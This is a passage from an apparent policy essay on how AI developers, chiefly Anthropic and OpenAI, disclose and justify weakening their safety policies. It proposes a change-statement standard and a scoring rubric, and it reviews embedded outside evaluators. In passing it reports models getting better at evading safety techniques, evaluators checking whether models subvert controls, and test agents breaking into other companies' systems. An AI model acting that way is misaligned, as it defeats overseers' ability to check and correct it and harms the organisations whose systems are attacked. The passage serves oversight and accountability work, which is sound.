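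These laws protect people from deception, and a bystander who never bought anything usually hasn't been deceived in the sense the laws cover. They also don't require a developer to have good reasons for changing a policy. A developer that announces "we are dropping this test because it costs too much" has been honest with its customers.

### Promises to investors

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. Its amended filing of November 2 did not yet set a price range or a date for the sale, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Leaves Valuation Undecided Ahead of Nasdaq Listing* (2026). Going public adds legal duties, because investors can sue over a filing that was misleading about something material when it took effect. They do not have to prove that the company meant to mislead them.

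Anthropic's S-1 filing gives investors several reasons to expect its safety practices to change. In *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) reports that the company warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company also says that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, which may make it harder to measure how well aligned they are. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the filing that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators but would not slow its development alone.

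A month later Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model. The delay might have surprised investors who had read the filing as Mowshowitz did, and investors care about delays to major products. If events have made a filing misleading, the company has to correct it before the sale, so investors may learn about some changes in safety practice sooner than the public otherwise would.

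Once a company's shares are trading, it has more freedom to stay silent. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue under the main anti-fraud rule over a pure omission, only over one that makes a statement misleading. Suppose Anthropic told shareholders in March that it tested every model for sabotage, then stopped the tests in April. Shareholders could sue if it repeated the claim in May, but they might have no case if it never raised the subject again.

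Vague statements are safer for companies in this area of law too. Courts regularly dismiss investors' claims over phrases like "commitment to safety" because no reasonable investor would rely on them. Claims over more specific statements can survive. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a federal court let BP's investors sue over the company's statements about how widely it applied a new safety system. The system did not cover rigs owned by contractors, such as the one that exploded. BP settled in 2016 for $175 million.

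Shareholders can sometimes get an explanation by threatening to vote against the directors, but Anthropic's public shareholders will have little such leverage. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board, and a company organised by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.

### How the duties compare with an agency's

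The table sets these laws beside the four questions that courts ask when an agency departs from its own policy.

| Law | Who decides whether the policy changed? | Must the company admit the change? | Must it give good reasons? | Must it consider reliance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The company at first, then a court if the Attorney General sues | Yes, if material, within 30 days | It must give a justification, which may be thin but not misleading | No |
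| RAISE Act (from 2027) | Much the same | Yes, if material, within 30 days | It must give a justification, and the new office could say more | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Every update counts | Yes, to the AI Office | It must say why, and the AI Office can press for more | No |
| Deceptive-practices law | Regulators and courts | Only if silence would mislead customers | No, but the reasons must be honest | No, though customers' choices help show that a promise mattered |
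| Securities law | Courts, mostly in investors' lawsuits | Only if silence would make another statement misleading | No, but the reasons must be honest | No |

None of these laws requires a company to weigh reliance interests. The closest equivalent applies to Anthropic because it is a public benefit corporation. Delaware law requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people "materially affected" by the company's conduct, and its stated public purpose. Those people probably include an engineer who took a lower salary because of a safety commitment, and a family that an engineered virus might kill.

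Neither could sue the directors for ignoring them. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and in a listed company they must hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Even then, informed directors with no conflict of interest will win unless no person of sound judgement would have approved their decision.

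## A proposed standard for explaining changes

No law requires an AI developer to explain a policy change as fully as a government agency must, and no company has promised to. Under the standard proposed here, a developer would publish a change statement explaining what it changed in its safety policy and why. The developer would have to explain more when the change removes more from the policy. Nobody outside the company could veto the change.

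### Four classes of change

For example, one of xAI's rules requires a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions on an internal test before release, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

| Class | How to recognise it | What xAI might do |
|---|---|---|
| Wording only | The developer's duties stay the same in every situation | Write "5%" instead of "1 in 20" |
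| Tightening | The developer must do more, or may do less | Lower the limit to 1 in 50 |
| Weakening | The developer may do something the old policy forbade, or skip something it required | Raise the limit to 1 in 10 |
| Removal of a core commitment | The developer drops a promise that the framework depends on, or makes it optional | Abolish the limit |

A commitment is core if it can stop the developer from training or releasing a model, or if the developer has used it to sum up the whole framework. Microsoft's promise to pause development when it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce, which METR also quotes, is core for the first reason. Developers should list their core commitments in advance, because they will be tempted to define "core" narrowly once they want to drop one. Changing "we will pause" to "we may pause" removes the commitment, as does setting a limit so loose that no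 plausible model would exceed it.

The developer should classify each altered clause separately, so that a new safeguard in one place cannot hide the loss of another elsewhere. When unsure between two classes, it should use the more demanding one. Anthropic said on its website that neither of its updates in version 3.1 significantly changed the substance of the policy. It said in that version's changelog that the new definition of its research-automation threshold involved "some substantive changes", so that definition could not be classified as a change in wording only.

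Under the proposal, even a change of wording needs a redline and a sentence saying that nothing else has changed, which gives readers a claim they can check. Having only two classes of change would be simpler. SB 53, for example, requires a justification only for material modifications, but this lets a company avoid explaining a change by calling it immaterial. Requiring full reasons for every change would make the important explanations hard to find among notes about typing errors.

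### What a change statement contains

| Part | Wording only | Tightening | Weakening | Removal of a core commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old and new text, with a redline | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The effect in one plain sentence | "Our duties are the same" | What the developer must now do | What it may now do that it could not before | The same, at the top of the announcement |
| Reasons and evidence | No | Brief reasons, if the change burdens outsiders | Yes | Yes, and an outside evaluator checks any unpublished evidence |
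| Earlier findings it now rejects, and why | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Alternatives it considered | No | No | At least one narrower change | A narrower change and a temporary suspension |
| Who relied on the old rule, and what it will do for them | No | No | Yes | Yes, after asking them |
| Who approved and who dissented | No | Who approved | Both | Both, with a signed opinion from the head of safety policy |
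| What would reverse the decision | No | No | Yes | Yes, with a date for review |

Even attentive readers can miss what a redline means, so developers should not rely on one alone, though that would be simpler. In 2023 Anthropic promised to write the tests for its fourth safety level before it trained any model at the third, and to do the same for each level after that. It dropped this promise in March 2025. The summary on its website mentioned a new commitment to review its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards, but not the promise this replaced. That May, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company might have abandoned one of its earliest promises. Obsolete then updated the article to say that a redline linked from Anthropic's page did discuss the change. Anthropic could have avoided the confusion by writing on the page, "We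 may now train models at one safety level before we have written the tests for the next."

Developers should also keep the old text online. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) is a good model. It archives former safety goals with their original wording, their target dates, and the dates on which the company completed or removed them. For example, it shows that Anthropic set a goal in February 2026 for finding flaws in its own biological and chemical filters, and completed it in October, almost three months early.

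A safety threshold usually rests on a judgement about danger, so a developer that changes one should say what it used to believe, and whether and why that has changed. Anthropic partly did this in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), when it stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards. It explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and that it now believed these abilities, at the level it had first considered, did not call for the stronger safeguards. It didn't say what it had learned that changed its mind.

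The requirement to discuss a narrower change comes from the airbag case. It is easy to meet when the developer has already chosen the narrower option. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July 2026, Anthropic stopped promising fully unredacted risk reports to all staff with regular clearance and promised them to at least 200 employees instead. Everyone else with clearance still gets a version with minimal redactions. In a few sentences, Anthropic told readers what it had withdrawn and how much it had kept, and explained that some information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

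The part about dissent is likely to be unpopular. Readers learn very little from a report that the board approved a change, because boards approve most of what executives put to them. They would learn much more from an objection by the people who run the tests. Publishing objectors' names could discourage people from objecting, so the company should summarise the objections and name only objectors who agree to be named. The head of safety policy is senior enough to sign an opinion, and should do so when the company removes a core commitment.

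Naming a result that would make a developer reverse its decision is more useful than saying, as companies often do, that the decision will be kept under review, because outsiders can later check whether that result has occurred. For example, a developer that relaxes a filter because attackers rarely get past it could promise to restore the old setting if testers get past the relaxed filter more than a stated number of times in a month.

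Some parts of the explanation will be short. On reliance, a company can simply write, "We asked our customers and evaluators, and none had planned around this rule," provided it did ask them. Requiring a specific fact in each part makes boilerplate harder to write.

### Thirty days' notice

Wording changes and tightenings could take effect on the day the developer publishes them. For a weakening, the developer would publish the draft and the change statement 30 days ahead and take comments for the first 14 days. Removing a core commitment would require 60 days' notice, with 30 days for comments. These periods are estimates of how long outsiders need to read a few pages and respond, and slightly different ones would also work.

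California has the simpler rule, which gives a company 30 days after a change to publish its justification. But an explanation published after the change cannot help an employee who wanted to argue against it or a customer who needed time to switch. Anthropic has never promised a fixed notice period, and its promise has become slightly weaker. In 2023 and 2024 it said it would publish changes before they took effect, but in version 3.4 it promises to publish them on or before the day they take effect.

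If the developer gave notice without inviting comments, it would have to guess who had relied on the old rule, and it would miss objections that outsiders noticed before its own staff did. Agencies in effect must answer every important comment, but for a developer, a page of replies to the main objections would be enough. This should keep the process from becoming so slow that companies avoid improving their policies. The parts of a revision that add safeguards would not have to wait for the rest. For example, Anthropic's April 2026 change letting its Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of risk reports could have taken effect immediately under this standard.

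### No weakening for a waiting model

A developer could give 30 days' notice and still weaken a rule to suit a particular model. The proposal therefore includes a standstill, which bars a developer from weakening a rule while a model that would breach it is awaiting release. The developer must first make the model comply or give up on releasing it. Large developers nearly always have a model awaiting release, but most models comply with most rules, so the standstill should rarely prevent a change.

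Requiring developers only to disclose the timing of a change would be milder, but readers still wouldn't know whether the developer would have met the old standard. In May 2025, Anthropic weakened its standard for security against insiders just before first applying that standard, to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic argued in the changelog that the few employees capable of stealing a model did not add much to the risk, since people seeking weapons were more likely to get past a model's filters than to steal the model. It did not say there whether its security would have met the old standard.

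Even the standstill might not have settled that case. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company applied the higher standard to Opus 4 as a precaution, before it was sure the model needed it. The company could have argued that no rule required the protection, so it could not have broken one. The standstill should therefore cover a model unless the developer can show that the old rule does not apply to it.

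The standstill's main drawback is that a badly designed test could hold back a harmless model. Developers can prepare for this by including a procedure for replacing faulty tests in the framework, as Anthropic did in 2023. If a model triggered a warning and the company lacked the next level of safeguards, it would pause training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If the test was too cautious and the model was not close to being dangerous, Anthropic would write new tests and update the policy before resuming training. A developer that follows such a procedure is applying its old policy, so the standstill would allow it. Readers would have more reason to trust the result if an outside evaluator confirmed that the test was faulty.

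### Emergencies

Suppose a new virus is spreading and a developer's filters stop hospital laboratories from getting a model's help with it. People could die if the developer waited 30 days to relax the filters. In an emergency like this, the developer would be allowed to change the rule at once, even during a standstill. It would have to announce the change the same day, publish the full change statement within 14 days, and restore the old rule after 90 days unless it had adopted the new one in the ordinary way.

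The proposal makes an exception for emergencies, because a responsible company would otherwise sometimes have to choose between breaking its policy and leaving people in danger. The exception needs limits, or almost anything could become an emergency. Anthropic's 2023 policy had a clause for extreme emergencies, under which the company would consult governments and present its case publicly "to the extent possible", but it set no deadline for the explanation or for restoring the restrictions. The proposal sets both deadlines and limits emergencies to cases where keeping the old rule for the notice period would itself put people in serious danger. Losing customers to a rival's new product would not be enough.

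### The late tests of 2024

Anthropic's longer testing interval shows what the standard would add to an explanation that was already fairly good. Under its 2023 policy, the company tested its models for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that counts better training methods as extra computing power. It also tested them every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools.

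On October 15, 2024, Anthropic extended the interval between rounds of testing from three months to six so that its teams could test more thoroughly. It also admitted that it had finished the latest round three days late. It said its staff had used the extra days to improve the tests, and it judged the risk minimal.

Both the reason and the admission that the tests were late were useful. But Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the post most readers would have seen first, mentioned the late tests and a need for "more flexibility" and left out the new interval.

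Under the proposed standard, the longer interval counts as a weakening. The next table shows what a complete change statement would have added. The sentences in quotation marks are drafts, and Anthropic did not write them.

| Part | What Anthropic published | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The new policy, and a changelog with both intervals | A redline |
| Effect | Six months in place of three | "We may now improve a model for six months, and take about another month to test it, before we know whether it needs stronger safeguards." |
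| Evidence | A statement that frequent testing had come at the expense of thorough testing | How long each round took, and which tests had suffered |
| Earlier findings | Nothing on why it had chosen three months | Why it no longer needed to check for improvements that often |
| Alternatives | None | "We considered a two-week grace period, and quick tests every three months with full ones every six." |
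| Reliance | Nothing | Whether staff or outside testers had planned around the old schedule |
| Approval | A general rule that the board approves changes after consulting the Trust | Any objections from the Trust or the testing teams |
| Reversal | Nothing | "We will return to three months if a model improves between tests by much more than we forecast." |

The second row includes an extra month because, under the new policy, six months of improvements trigger a full assessment that Anthropic should "ideally" finish within about a month. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critique of the 2024 version, called the new schedule weaker than the original and asked for a firm commitment to a full assessment at least every six months.

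Tests that ran three days late are poor evidence for doubling a three-month interval, because a one-week grace period would have covered the delay. Anthropic's argument about quality is better, but without figures, readers can't tell whether the teams needed three more months or just a few weeks.

Anthropic could have made a stronger case for the longer interval with a number from its own policy. In a footnote, it informally estimated that techniques applied after a model's main training were equivalent to a threefold increase in effective compute each year. At a steady rate, that is about 1.3-fold over three months and 1.7-fold over six. Both are well below the fourfold increase that triggers a full assessment, so on average the longer interval would add little danger. However, improvements may not arrive steadily, and Anthropic wrote in the same document that it had no metric for them yet.

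A complete statement would also have discussed how the longer interval between tests combined with a change to the safety margin. In 2023 Anthropic designed its tests to give a warning slightly before a model reached the level of real concern, and aimed for a sixfold margin of effective compute so that training could safely continue during testing. In 2024 it replaced the sixfold figure with informal forecasts of how much a model would improve before the next round. Models have more time to improve during a longer interval, so the margin matters more. Anthropic explained each change but not their combined effect. It did, however, let the officer who runs the policy order a full assessment early.

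Anthropic's least convincing point was that the longer interval would "resolve" the lateness. When a company misses a deadline and then doubles the time allowed, people wonder what will happen when it misses the next one. Anthropic would have done better to report the breach separately and defend the new interval on its merits. Under the proposal, it would also have followed the three-month rule until November 14 while people commented on the draft.

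### Does this punish candid companies?

People know about the three-day delay only because Anthropic reported it. In the same disclosure, the company admitted that it had replaced some placeholder tests without updating its policy, although the old text could be read as requiring an update. Outsiders would have had little chance of discovering either. A company that hid such things would have escaped the criticism in the last few paragraphs. If critics use every admission against the company that made it, lawyers will advise companies to admit less.

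This is a serious objection, and the standard can only partly meet it. The change itself creates the duty to explain, so a company that says nothing about a change breaks the standard more badly than one that explains it imperfectly. Anyone who scores companies should rate a missing statement below a weak one. When a company reports its own small breaches, such as tests that finish three days late, critics should treat this as a sign that its checks are working. If every developer published change statements, admitting that a policy had been weakened would become routine and attract less attention.

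But a company with many firm promises would still have to write more change statements than one with a few vague ones. The proposal limits this burden by requiring very little explanation when a company tightens a policy or changes only its wording, and it can't do much more without excusing companies that break their promises. Williams and Freund's view that honesty about constraints is better than a promise nobody will keep also supports the standard, because a change statement gives a company a place to be honest about its constraints.

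### Can small developers afford it?

The cost of a statement is modest for a company that can train a leading model. If two senior employees each spent a 40-hour week on it, at $200 an hour, it would cost $16,000. Large developers already do some of this work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers five groups of recent policy changes in about two pages.

The same two weeks would be a real distraction for a start-up with fifteen employees. But small companies tend to have shorter policies, and much of what they add fills gaps. Magic, a coding start-up whose policy is among those METR compares, promised to publish its full set of safeguards by the time it finished putting the policy into practice. Publishing them would not weaken the policy, so Magic would not need a full change statement.

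Exempting small developers altogether, as SB 53 does for its framework duties, would go too far, because a model that helps people make a virus is just as dangerous when a small company releases it. A developer below California's revenue threshold of $500 million could instead skip the comment period and the outside check, and limit its evidence to a paragraph. It would still publish the redline, the plain sentence and its reasons before a weaker policy took effect, and it would observe the standstill, which requires no writing.

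## How outsiders can judge an explanation

Most people will rely on researchers, journalists and watchdogs to compare a new safety policy with the old one. Those reviewers need a shared method, because without one readers can't tell whether a harsh verdict reflects a bad explanation or a hostile reviewer. The method below works on any announcement of a weaker policy, even if the developer did not publish a full change statement.

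### Seven steps

1. Obtain both versions. Companies sometimes overwrite the old page, so it is worth saving each policy when it appears. Web archives hold many of the rest.
2. Make a redline, which software can do in seconds. Footnotes and definitions deserve the closest reading. Anthropic changed which thieves it promised to stop by editing one footnote.
3. Classify each altered clause as a change of wording, a tightening, a weakening or the removal of a core commitment. It is best to do this before reading the company's announcement, which may sway the result.
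4. List the company's reasons and write each one beside the change it explains. Some weakenings will have nothing beside them. OpenAI's narrower definition of dangerous biological threats in 2025 would have shown up as a blank.
5. Check each reason against public evidence, and mark it as supported, contradicted or impossible to check.
6. Look for omissions. The old policy often contains the narrower option that the company passed over, and customers, evaluators and former staff can say whether they had relied on the old rule. Signs of pretext, such as a convenient date, belong in the notes here.
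7. Score the explanation. Two people should do this separately and compare their scores only afterwards.

The fifth step is the hardest. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies is premature because the companies rarely make structured, falsifiable claims about risk. For example, nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Policy changes are somewhat easier to check, since companies often justify them with ordinary facts such as how long a test took or what a rival released. When a reason rests on an unsettled question about models, reviewers should mark it as impossible to check rather than guess.

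### A rubric

| Question | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the developer admit the change? | It said nothing, or denied that anything had changed | It said the policy had changed, but not what it had given up | It said what it used to promise and that the promise had ended |
| When did it tell people? | After the change took effect | The same day | Early enough for them to object or prepare |
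| Are the reasons specific and relevant? | It gave none, or only one that would fit any change | They are specific but have little to do with the policy's purpose | They are specific and bear on the policy's purpose |
| Does the evidence support them? | It gave none, or public evidence contradicts them | It gave evidence that outsiders cannot check | Outsiders can check the evidence, or an independent evaluator has |
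| Did it deal with its earlier findings? | It ignored them | It mentioned them without saying what was wrong | It explained why it no longer accepts them, or showed that they still hold |
| Did it discuss a narrower change? | No | It named one but not why it rejected it | It explained why the obvious one would not do |
| Did it consider people who relied on the old rule? | No | It mentioned them in general terms | It said what they would lose and what it would do for them, or that it had asked and found nobody |
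| Did it say what would reverse the decision? | No | It promised to keep the decision under review | It named a result that would reverse it |

The highest possible total is 16. A developer that scores 0 on the first question should fail regardless of its total because, as the Supreme Court reasoned in *Fox*, an agency that does not acknowledge a change cannot have explained it. Reviewers should score only changes that weaken or remove core commitments.

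Suppose a developer has promised that outside biologists will test every new model before release. On March 1 it announces:

> From April 1, outside biologists will no longer test every model before release. In the last three rounds they found no danger that our own team had missed, and waiting for them delayed each release by weeks. We considered keeping them for our largest models but decided against it. We know this will disappoint some of our partners.

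Two raters score this invented statement:

| Question | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | 2 | 2 |
| Timing | 2 | 2 |
| Reasons | 2 | 1 |
| Evidence | 1 | 1 |
| Earlier findings | 0 | 0 |
| Narrower change | 1 | 1 |
| Reliance | 1 | 0 |
| Reversal | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 9 | 7 |

They agree on six questions out of eight, or 75%, but two people handing out scores at random would also agree sometimes. Rater A gave three 2s, three 1s and two 0s, while Rater B gave two 2s, three 1s and three 0s. If each had dealt out those same scores at random, they would have matched on about 33% of questions:

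(3 × 2 + 3 × 3 + 2 × 3) ÷ (8 × 8) = 21 ÷ 64

A common measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. It is 0 when raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Here it is (0.75 − 0.33) ÷ (1 − 0.33), or about 0.63. That is respectable, but eight scores are far too few to trust it, since one more disagreement would have lowered it to roughly 0.4. Testing whether the rubric works would require dozens of statements.

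The disagreements are useful because they show which definitions are too loose. Rater A gave full marks for the reasons because the biologists' results bear on safety. Rater B took a point off because the other reason, delay, does not, and the company didn't say which reason had mattered more. On reliance, Rater A counted the mention of partners, but Rater B thought that "disappoint" didn't describe what they would lose. The raters can tighten both definitions before scoring the next statement. They should still publish both sets of scores, since an average of 8 would hide the disagreement.

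It also helps to pick raters who disagree about AI policy in general. Two critics of the industry might agree on every score only because they share a bias against it.

### Why not just say whether the company was right?

Outsiders are free to attack a developer's choice, but they should do so separately from scoring its explanation. A rater who thinks outside biologists are indispensable will be tempted to give the statement zeros throughout, a temptation that judges reviewing an agency also have to resist. If raters gave in to it, a reviewer who wants AI development to stop would fail every weakening of a safety policy, and one who thinks the dangers are imaginary would pass them all. The scores would then reflect the reviewers' views on AI instead of the quality of the explanations. Companies would also have no reason to explain themselves better, because a better explanation would not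 change the result.

When METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it judged the conclusion separately from the argument for it. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR agreed, but found the published evidence inadequate to establish this. Anthropic had relied on a survey about how people inside the company used the model, and METR criticised its small sample and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR was persuaded by other evidence, including its own tests.

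A clear and honest account of a reckless decision could still score 14 out of 16. Readers should see the score next to a separate opinion about the danger, so they don't mistake it for a safety rating.

### Ratings and trackers that already exist

Several groups assess safety frameworks, but they mostly grade the policy rather than the explanation for changing it. In 2024, researchers at GovAI proposed a rubric with seven criteria, including how credible a framework is and how much outside scrutiny it allows. Graders mark a framework from A to F on each criterion, guided by 21 more specific indicators. The paper did not include any grades. Because the criteria are broad, graders must rely heavily on their own judgment, and they could give two versions of a policy the same mark even if the second dropped an important promise.

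SaferAI, a French non-profit, uses 65 narrower criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. In late 2025 it assessed twelve companies, which scored between 8% and 35%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every point would have scored only about 50%. After Anthropic rewrote its policy in October 2024, SaferAI cut the company's score from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5, mainly because vaguer thresholds had replaced precise ones. The ratings can therefore show that a policy has weakened, but they depend on what the policy contains, so a company gets the same score whether it explains a deletion well or says nothing about it.

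The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers much more than frameworks. Krishan's *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike That Killed* (2026) describes the Summer 2026 edition, in which seven experts graded nine companies. That edition found that the industry was reversing its bans on military use and its red lines, and failing on "existential safety". The same week, Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported that a third-party review had found that leading companies had "quietly backed away from some safety protocols".

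Anthropic ranked first in the index, leading in five of the six areas, less than five months after it dropped its implied promise to pause. That may be fair, since a company can weaken its policy and still be better than its rivals. The experts also criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements". Because the ranking combines so many issues, a reader cannot tell from it how a company treated any particular promise.

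METR's comparison of safety policies sorts their contents by shared elements, such as conditions for halting development and intentions to update the policy, without ranking the companies. When a company calls a safeguard impractical, the comparison is useful for checking whether a rival has kept it. Readers still have to judge for themselves whether similar words amount to similar promises.

The Midas Project comes closest to reviewing changes. Its Watchtower dashboard tracks both policy edits and apparent violations, and Gallagher sorts recent cases by whether the company evaded, ignored or changed its rules. The group's persistence sometimes gets results. A week after Google said that its old risk evaluations covered the updated Deep Think, the company released Gemini 3.1 Pro with separate safety documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along.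 This is plausible but unproven, and a watchdog that sees only public documents often cannot confirm such inferences. The Midas Project is also an advocacy group that picks its own cases, so its findings do not show which company explains itself best.

### Who can see the internal record?

Most reviewers lack the access they need to check a company's stated reason against its internal record. In September 2026 Amodei promised to give outside evaluators "employee-like access", and Sam Altman soon promised the same for OpenAI.

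Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun work. Anthropic said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything, so it would let evaluators see the evidence and share their conclusions. A Japanese news report, 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026), gives the terms. Six METR staff have company computers, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team. They cannot see customer data or confidential legal advice, and normally cannot see how the models are built. They may publish their analysis without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can remove information in agreed categories and makes the final decision on what falls into them. METR can say publicly how much access it actually had. Anthropic's other evaluators see less and have weaker rights to publish.

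OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November, with four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their access is narrower:

- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert the company's controls. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.
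- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of one kind of training, and expects to test the company's monitoring.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

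OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be cut from Apollo's and Transluce's reports, but both may say how the cuts affected their conclusions.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the programme but notes that OpenAI presented it as meeting a different commitment and did not mention Altman's pledge. The pledge still stands if the pilot is only a first step, but if OpenAI intends nothing more, it has weakened the pledge without admitting it.

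None of the OpenAI assignments covers changes to the Preparedness Framework. The assessors are studying models and safeguards, and they could do all of that work without learning why OpenAI had dropped a commitment. Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closer to covering policy changes. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes Amodei's original pledge that evaluators would verify "adherence to safety practices and commitments". But a company that rewrites a commitment and then follows the new version is still adhering to its commitments. METR's staff could probably find the internal discussion of a rewrite, except for any part that went through the lawyers, but the announced terms don't require them to look.

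Evaluators with this kind of access can find gaps between public and private reasoning. Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 public risk report that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". This matters because Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends on whether the pace of progress has doubled. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its early warning threshold, which readers of the public report alone would have had less reason to suspect.

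Outsiders could not check METR's reasoning. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic could cut anything non-public from that assessment, a broader right than the one it announced in October. When a committee of the British House of Commons asked about the redactions, Anthropic refused to supply the missing material, even privately. White (2026), who runs Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, conceded in the company's reply that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

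Gyges thinks METR is too close to Anthropic to check it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. Those are real weaknesses, but METR has been willing to call Anthropic's evidence inadequate, which suggests it is not deferential. Steadier funding and legal protection would help more than finding evaluators who know nobody in the industry. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic aims to propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including financially.

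A company could add policy changes to an evaluator's job with one clause in their contract. Each time the company weakened a safety policy, the evaluator would ask to read the internal memo about the change and publish one of four findings: the stated reasons match the memo, they partly match it, they do not match it, or the company refused to show it. A finding that short would contain no trade secrets, so the company would have little excuse to redact it.

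### Consequences without a court

Outsiders can't send a bad explanation back to a company, but they can make it awkward or expensive.

The easiest way for outsiders to test an explanation is to publish questions about it. A reviewer can send the company a list of the commitments it weakened without explanation, then post the list with the date and any reply. Companies often answer. Google gave the Midas Project a second statement about Deep Think when the group pressed it. Amodei replied at length after Nathan Calvin of Encode published a list of complaints about Anthropic. Mowshowitz recounts that Amodei conceded the company could have handled three of them better, including its leaked draft bill, but defended the rewritten safety policy. METR got further with its review of the February risk report, since it expected Anthropic to revise the public version to address its criticisms. Detailed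 questions about evidence seem more likely to change a document than general complaints about a company's direction.

Boards have more power, because they can refuse to approve a change until executives explain it properly. The OpenAI Foundation's board could use Transluce's unredacted findings to do this, because its safety committee will receive them. But *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of the company, points out that nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the board of the business. One of the other two is Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. OpenAI appointed him in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline in an agreement with California's Attorney General that required another director who wasn't on the business's board. So a regulator has changed who reviews OpenAI's decisions. No board at a leading developer is widely known to have sent back a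 weaker safety policy.

State regulators are also willing to sue AI developers under ordinary consumer law. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October over claims that ChatGPT harms minors, using a consumer-protection case against Meta as their template. The suit is not about a change of safety policy, though.

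Customers can get a company to reverse a decision quickly when they lose something they use. In August 2025 OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users within days because so many people complained. Few of them would notice if a safety policy dropped its threshold for biological weapons. Amodei says that customers and the media sometimes push companies to copy a rival's safety practices, but he gives no examples. Large business customers are better placed than individuals because they can ask for contracts that require a developer to give advance notice of any weakening of its safety policy.

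Staff probably have the most influence, because skilled researchers are hard to replace and rivals want to hire them. In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had threatened to take back the shares of departing employees who refused to promise never to criticise it. After its own staff and others protested, the company apologised and dropped the terms. The demand was specific and easy for OpenAI to meet. Resignations have a weaker record. Barrett (2026), in *AI safety shake-up*, reported in mid-February that safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly quit within a week of each other. Eight days later, Anthropic published the rewrite that removed its implied promise to pause. The researchers may have had other reasons for leaving, and people who leave can no longer argue against the next change from inside. Google's employees stayed and protested in 2018, and won a pledge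 on weapons that lasted almost seven years.

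## Two policy rewrites of 2026 put to the standard

In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew the best-known promise in its safety policy. In August, after AI agents in one of its tests had broken into other companies' systems, OpenAI made its training rules stricter and said that its Preparedness Framework would change too. Anthropic published its new text and its reasons on the same day, whereas OpenAI changed its practice first and did not appear to have published a new text by early December.

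### What version 3.0 removed

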